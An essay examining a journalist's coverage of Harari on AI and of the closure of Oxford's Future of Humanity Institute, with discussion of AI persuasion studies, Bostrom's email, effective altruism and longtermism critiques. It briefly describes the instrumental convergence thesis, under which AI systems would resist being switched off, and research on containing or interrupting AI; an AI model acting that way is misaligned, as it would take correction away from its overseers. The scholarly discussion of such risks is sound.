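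A later experiment, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. AI beat them by 4.6 points. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, whereas AI replied almost instantly with 294. When the researchers restricted AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters they had coached. AI's advantage therefore seems to have come mostly from how much it could say.

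Other evidence on personalisation is mixed. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, given demographic details about its opponent, was more persuasive than a human in roughly two-thirds of trials. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. Appeals personalised for the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt to users' physiology, cites large studies in which targeting added little to a strong generic prompt.

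These experiments don't rule out Harari's prediction, because he had in mind a system that gathers enormous amounts of data on each person, and a few survey answers are a poor substitute. But he was right to expect machines that could change minds, and so far they seem able to do it with very little information about the person. The data ownership laws he recommended to Anthony would do little about a chatbot that persuades people by producing arguments faster than anyone can check them.

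### How hard did Anthony press him?

Anthony's best question is about Harari's reputation. He writes that Harari's prose is so clear and his arguments so compelling that readers may think they are in the company of "a great seer", and asks whether this worries Harari. "Yes," Harari replies, "especially as I don't have the answers". A year earlier, Anthony had written that it was tempting to see Harari as an "all-purpose sage". But Harari mainly has to be modest about solutions to answer the question, and his boldest claims are about the problem.

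Anthony also says that Harari puts almost every question in "moderating language" and keeps acknowledging guesswork. The passage Anthony quotes about authority only partly supports this. Harari writes that authority will "probably" shift to computers, but in the same sentence he says without qualification that the two revolutions "will produce" algorithms that understand his feelings much better than he can.

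Anthony presses these premises less than he had pressed Tegmark on controlling a superior intelligence. In the published interviews, he doesn't ask how anyone could tell that a machine understood a feeling, or why understanding voters would entitle it to decide for them. In his toughest question in the Listener, he takes the argument for granted and asks what hope remains of changing course. Harari suggests a treaty on autonomous weapons, laws on data, and more care about what people let their smartphones collect. Anthony was more combative when Harari complained in 2017 that people mistake fictions such as nations for real things, objecting that these fictions often inspire great achievements.

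He also names Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg among the fans of *Sapiens*, but doesn't ask why the head of Facebook would admire someone who warns about companies like Facebook. A New York Times profile (2018) raised that question two months later. Harari said one possibility was that his message was "not threatening" to them.

### Harari's later view

In 2018 Harari mostly feared what governments and companies would do with data. By *Nexus* (2024), he was more concerned with what AI might do by itself. He retells Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and then can't make it stop. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he told Gardels that AI is an agent, not a tool, because it can make decisions. Unlike a printing press, an AI could choose for itself what to print.

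*Nexus* also contains a better defence of democracy than the one Harari had given Anthony, and it doesn't depend on people knowing their own feelings better than anyone or anything else does. Harari told Gardels that a dictatorship sends all its information to one centre, while a democracy spreads information and decisions widely and has elections, courts and free media to correct mistakes. The Soviet Union failed partly because the people at its centre couldn't process so much information. He suggested, only as a hypothesis, that AI might remove that disadvantage. But an AI would still make mistakes, and a dictatorship would have no way to correct them.

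Harari has also changed his mind about how machines might influence people. In *What Happens When the Bots (and AI) Compete for Your Love?*, he argues that the battle is shifting "from attention to intimacy", as chatbots converse with people while pretending to be human. Experiments on persuasion provide little evidence about this so far, because the conversations in the 2025 study lasted nine minutes on average, while a person might confide in the same chatbot for years.

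Harari has since become more alarmed. El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported his view that the world might cross critical thresholds by 2028. That October he spoke in London with the journalists Maria Ressa and Carole Cadwalladr, whose reporting for The Observer had exposed Cambridge Analytica. The Nerve published an extract as *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), in which he opposed a general halt to AI because it could do much good in medicine and transport, but said "don't race to superintelligence". In 2017 he had told The Observer's readers that stopping technological progress was impossible and that they should concentrate on how to use it, but now, like Tegmark, he wants to hold back the development of superintelligence.

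He also told Ressa that no entity had ever controlled a more intelligent one, and that chickens don't control humans. But he had told Gardels that nuclear physicists usually take orders from experts in mythology or ideology, who have power because they can organise large numbers of people. Chickens can't organise, and they had no say in what humans would be like.

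## How did he report the closing of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute?

Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford closed on 16 April 2024. Anthony, who had likened Tegmark's institute to it in 2017, wrote a feature about it that came out on 28 April under the headline "'Eugenics on steroids': the toxic and contested legacy of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute".

### What the institute did

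Bostrom founded the institute in 2005 with money from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who had just given Oxford more than £70 million. The first grant paid for a few people for three years. They worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, such as improving people's mental abilities. AI became a main subject around 2011, according to the final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, by Sandberg (2024), one of the institute's longest-serving researchers. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*.

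The institute's researchers helped turn vague worries about AI into arguments that people could examine. According to the orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, systems with very different goals would have reasons to do some of the same dangerous things, such as gathering resources or stopping people from switching them off, because these actions help achieve nearly any goal. Tegmark's anthill analogy draws on both ideas.

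They also did more practical work. They surveyed AI experts about when machines might reach human level, and found little agreement. They studied how to isolate an AI or interrupt it safely, and modelled how a winner-takes-all race could push developers to neglect safety. In 2017 Allan Dafoe started a programme there on AI governance, which left Oxford in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. After a period at the institute, Jan Leike helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. In this method, which every major language model now depends on, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer.

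Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at the institute, told the journalist Tom Ough that a good part of its research was poor and perhaps harmful. She objected to sorting existential risks into separate categories such as AI and pandemics when the same institutions and incentives may produce several of them. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of his book about people who work on catastrophic risks, Ough (2025) also raises the possibility that *Superintelligence* made company bosses more alert to the power of advanced AI. Sam Altman, who went on to run OpenAI, had called it the best thing he had seen on AI risk.

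### What Anthony told his readers first

The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group critical of human genetic enhancement, reproduced the feature's opening. Anthony wrote that the closure was "quietly announced" and that the institute "shut down without warning", with only a brief statement on its website at first. He said the institute was dedicated to studying existential risks and that several technology billionaires had praised and funded it. He then introduced Bostrom by citing *Superintelligence* and a 2003 paper arguing that we might be living in a computer simulation.

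The closure came "without warning" for the public, but not for the staff. The philosophy faculty, which housed the institute, had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. The timing could still surprise staff. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher there, told Ough that he heard the news in March 2024 from a university IT worker who needed his computer back.

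Billionaires also mattered more to the institute's funding in its second decade than in its first. According to Sandberg's figures, 60 per cent of the funding from 2005 to 2016 came from Martin's school at Oxford, 20 per cent from the insurer Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. The largest grant, £13.3 million, came in 2018 from Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The hiring freeze left much of that grant unspent.

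Anthony's opening is fairly neutral. The headline is much harsher, although "contested" indicates that the institute had defenders. Anyone who read only the headline would probably assume Oxford closed the institute because of its ideas.

### Why Oxford closed it

The institute blamed the faculty for its closure. Its closing statement, which 404 Media quoted in *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, referred to "increasing administrative headwinds". Sandberg calls it "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One administrator invented a joke unit, the Oxford, equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

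Sandberg also accepts some of the blame. He writes that the institute invested too little in university politics, made "serious missteps" in communicating with other parts of Oxford, and handled its own growth badly.

Ough gives more of the faculty's likely grievances. Institute staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Niel Bowerman, another former staff member, thought the faculty wanted peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while the institute wanted ideas that could improve the world.

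Jan Kulveit, who led a forecasting project early in the Covid pandemic, wanted to expand it to warn the whole world about a second wave. A philanthropist offered the money, but the university's rules made the grant too difficult to accept. Later the institute asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which staff said was badly received. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the institute's programme for young researchers, resigned with a letter criticising Bostrom's management, and the letter reached the faculty. Bostrom thought this set the institute back by about a year.

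The order of events makes it hard to blame the closure mainly on scandal. The freeze began in 2020. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who had been funding effective altruist causes, wasn't exposed as a fraud until late 2022, and Bostrom's old email became public in January 2023. Both may have lost the institute allies, but neither can explain the freeze. Bostrom told Ough that the reason Oxford gave was a lack of operational capacity to manage the institute, and that the university said no when he asked whether the email had played a part. Oxford hasn't contradicted him.

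Most of this history comes from the institute's side. Sandberg admits his account is neither unbiased nor complete. Ough had visited the institute as an admiring young reporter and relied heavily on its former staff. The faculty's chair, Chris Timpson, declined to comment. The university gave Ough only a general statement that it regularly considers the best structures for research. It also recognised the institute's "important contribution".

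Ough pointed out that the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a more conventional Oxford centre with similar interests, had survived under the same faculty. That comparison is now out of date, because GPI closed at the end of July 2025, according to its *History of GPI*. Oxford was still interested in AI, and within four months of closing Bostrom's institute it announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the philosophy faculty, with entirely different staff.

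### Bostrom's email and apology

In 1996, when he was 23, Bostrom wrote to a mailing list for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to radically improve human bodies and minds. In a discussion about offensive ways of communicating, he wrote "Blacks are more stupid than whites" and said that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He added that he didn't dislike black people, but that most people would take the sentence as an expression of hatred, and he used a racial slur to spell out that interpretation. The Daily Beast's *Nick Bostrom, Oxford Philosopher, Admits Writing Racist N-Word Email* printed most of the passage.

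Bostrom published the email himself on 9 January 2023, after hearing that somebody was searching the list's archives. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he wrote that he had first apologised within 24 hours of sending it and that "I completely repudiate this disgusting email". He condemned unequal access to education, nutrition and health care, which he said sometimes led to differences in cognitive capacity, but left it to others to debate whether genes also contribute to such differences between groups. Many critics wanted him to reject the original claim outright, which he did not do. He also said that the email did not represent his views "then or now", which is hard to reconcile with his 1996 statement that he thought the claim was true.

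Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated. In August 2023 it told him that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and that it believed his apology was sincere.

### Did the institute give rise to effective altruism?

The feature's standfirst said the institute had given "rise to" effective altruism, which is only partly right. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the institute, was one of the movement's founders, but his starting point was global poverty. He had been persuaded by Peter Singer's argument that if you would ruin your coat to save a child drowning in a pond, you should also give up the price of the coat to save a child far away.

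In 2009 Ord met William MacAskill, then a graduate student, and they talked for five hours in a graveyard about how to give well. They set up Giving What We Can, whose members give away a tenth of their income. Ord showed in an early paper that some health programmes in poor countries do many times more good than others for the same money, so a donor who chooses carelessly could lose 99 per cent of the possible benefit. None of this depended on Bostrom's ideas about extinction.

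The institute changed what many effective altruists cared about. Sandberg describes "substantial cross-pollination", in which the movement took up existential risk and the institute learned to choose research by how much difference it could make.

It would be fairer to say that the institute "gave rise to" longtermism, which focuses on the far future. MacAskill proposed the name in October 2017, according to a post of his quoted in *Remarks about longtermism inspired by Torres*. One of longtermism's foundations, Bostrom's 2003 paper on "astronomical waste", predates the institute. Bostrom argued that a civilisation spread across the stars could contain so many happy lives that even a short delay in settling space would be an enormous loss. But he put safety before speed, because extinction would lose everything. Even *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile essay in Radical Philosophy,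 treats longtermists as a subset of effective altruists, many of them affiliated with the institute.

The mistake was common and may be an editor's rather than Anthony's. *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*, an article in the student newspaper Cherwell, also listed effective altruism among the theories the institute had developed.

### Where "eugenics on steroids" came from

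The phrase comes from *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, a January 2023 Truthdig essay by Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist who had found Bostrom's email. Torres applied the phrase to longtermism. The Observer's headline applied it to the institute's legacy, and Cherwell's headline made it an accusation against the institute itself.

Eugenics was the movement to improve a population by controlling who had children, and governments used it to justify forced sterilisation. Torres argues that prejudices behind it persist among longtermists. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom's list of existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intellectually able people might have more children than more able people. In 2017 he and Sandberg repeated the claim that IQ and fertility are negatively correlated in many modern societies. One of the papers they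 cited compared the test scores and family sizes of white and nonwhite people.

Torres's other argument is about longtermists' hopes for the future. Ord wrote that keeping humanity for ever as it is might squander its potential. Julian Huxley, an early promoter of transhumanism, had used similar language in 1950 and later became president of the British Eugenics Society. Torres argues that the old eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock, whereas longtermists would replace it with a superior "posthuman" one. "On steroids" refers to this greater ambition. Torres says that not every longtermist or effective altruist holds the views the essay attacks.

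Some of this evidence damages Bostrom, but the passage on dysgenic pressures is weaker evidence against him than it seems. A list of everything that might ruin humanity's future will include unlikely dangers, and Bostrom added that IQ scores had been rising and that human evolution was probably too slow for the problem to matter. In his apology he said that he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand it. He favoured letting parents choose genetic screening and some enhancements, which is different from a state deciding who may reproduce. Critics can reasonably answer that parents also face social pressure when they choose, and that rich parents would have more options.

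Torres's argument doesn't show that caring about future people commits anyone to eugenics. Someone can believe that people in the year 3000 matter as much as people today, and work to prevent pandemics for that reason, without any view about who should be born. To favor creating posthumans, a longtermist also has to believe that enhanced people would be better or have better lives. Ord seems to believe something like that. The usual definition of existential risk makes it easy to assume this without noticing, because it includes the loss of humanity's "potential", and somebody has to decide what that potential is.

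### Does the distant future crowd out the present?

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) offer a more recent critique, which leaves eugenics aside, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They accept that future people matter but object to the calculations longtermists make about them. With the 80 trillion future people in MacAskill's interviews, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save 80,000 lives on average. By that calculation, it would be better than a hospital certain to save 10,000 people, although nobody can measure a risk that precisely. Loi and colleagues argue that such sums make guesses look like science and leave little room for human rights, which can't be added up in the same way.

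The philosopher David Thorstad, who worked at the Global Priorities Institute, found a further problem with the sums. Suppose that humanity has a chance *r* of dying out in each century, and that each century it survives is worth *v*. The expected value of the future is then:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

If *r* is 20 per cent, the future is worth 4*v*. Removing this century's risk raises that to 5*v*, a gain of one century's value. If *r* is 1 per cent, the future is worth 99*v*, and removing this century's risk still adds only one century's value. The astronomical numbers therefore depend on the risk falling later and staying low, or on later centuries being worth far more than this one.

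MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, a former researcher at Bostrom's institute, made a different case for preparing in their 2025 essay *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Loi and colleagues quote their estimate that the effective cognitive labour of AI models was growing more than twentyfold a year. Business could go on as usual only if the trends behind that growth all but stopped. MacAskill and Moorhouse warned that some problems, including new weapons and autocracies that depend on AI, would arrive before superintelligence could help solve them. If they are right about the speed, people alive today are at risk, so the case for preparing does not depend on trillions of descendants.

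Loi and colleagues call this thinking technological determinism because it treats superintelligence as something that will happen to people instead of something they can choose. That is a fair criticism of company bosses who say superintelligence is coming and build it anyway, but not of those who signed the 2025 call to prohibit it, since prohibiting something inevitable would be pointless. Loi and colleagues also complain that MacAskill and Moorhouse neglect environmental damage, and that worries about extinction draw money away from addressing the harms AI is already doing. Open Philanthropy alone had put $336 million into AI safety research.

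Money spent on one problem can't be spent on another, but the choice doesn't have to be between the present and the distant future. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in a 2025 book chapter that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. In a country of 330 million people, cutting by one in a thousand the chance of a disaster that would kill everyone saves 330,000 lives on average, even without counting future generations.
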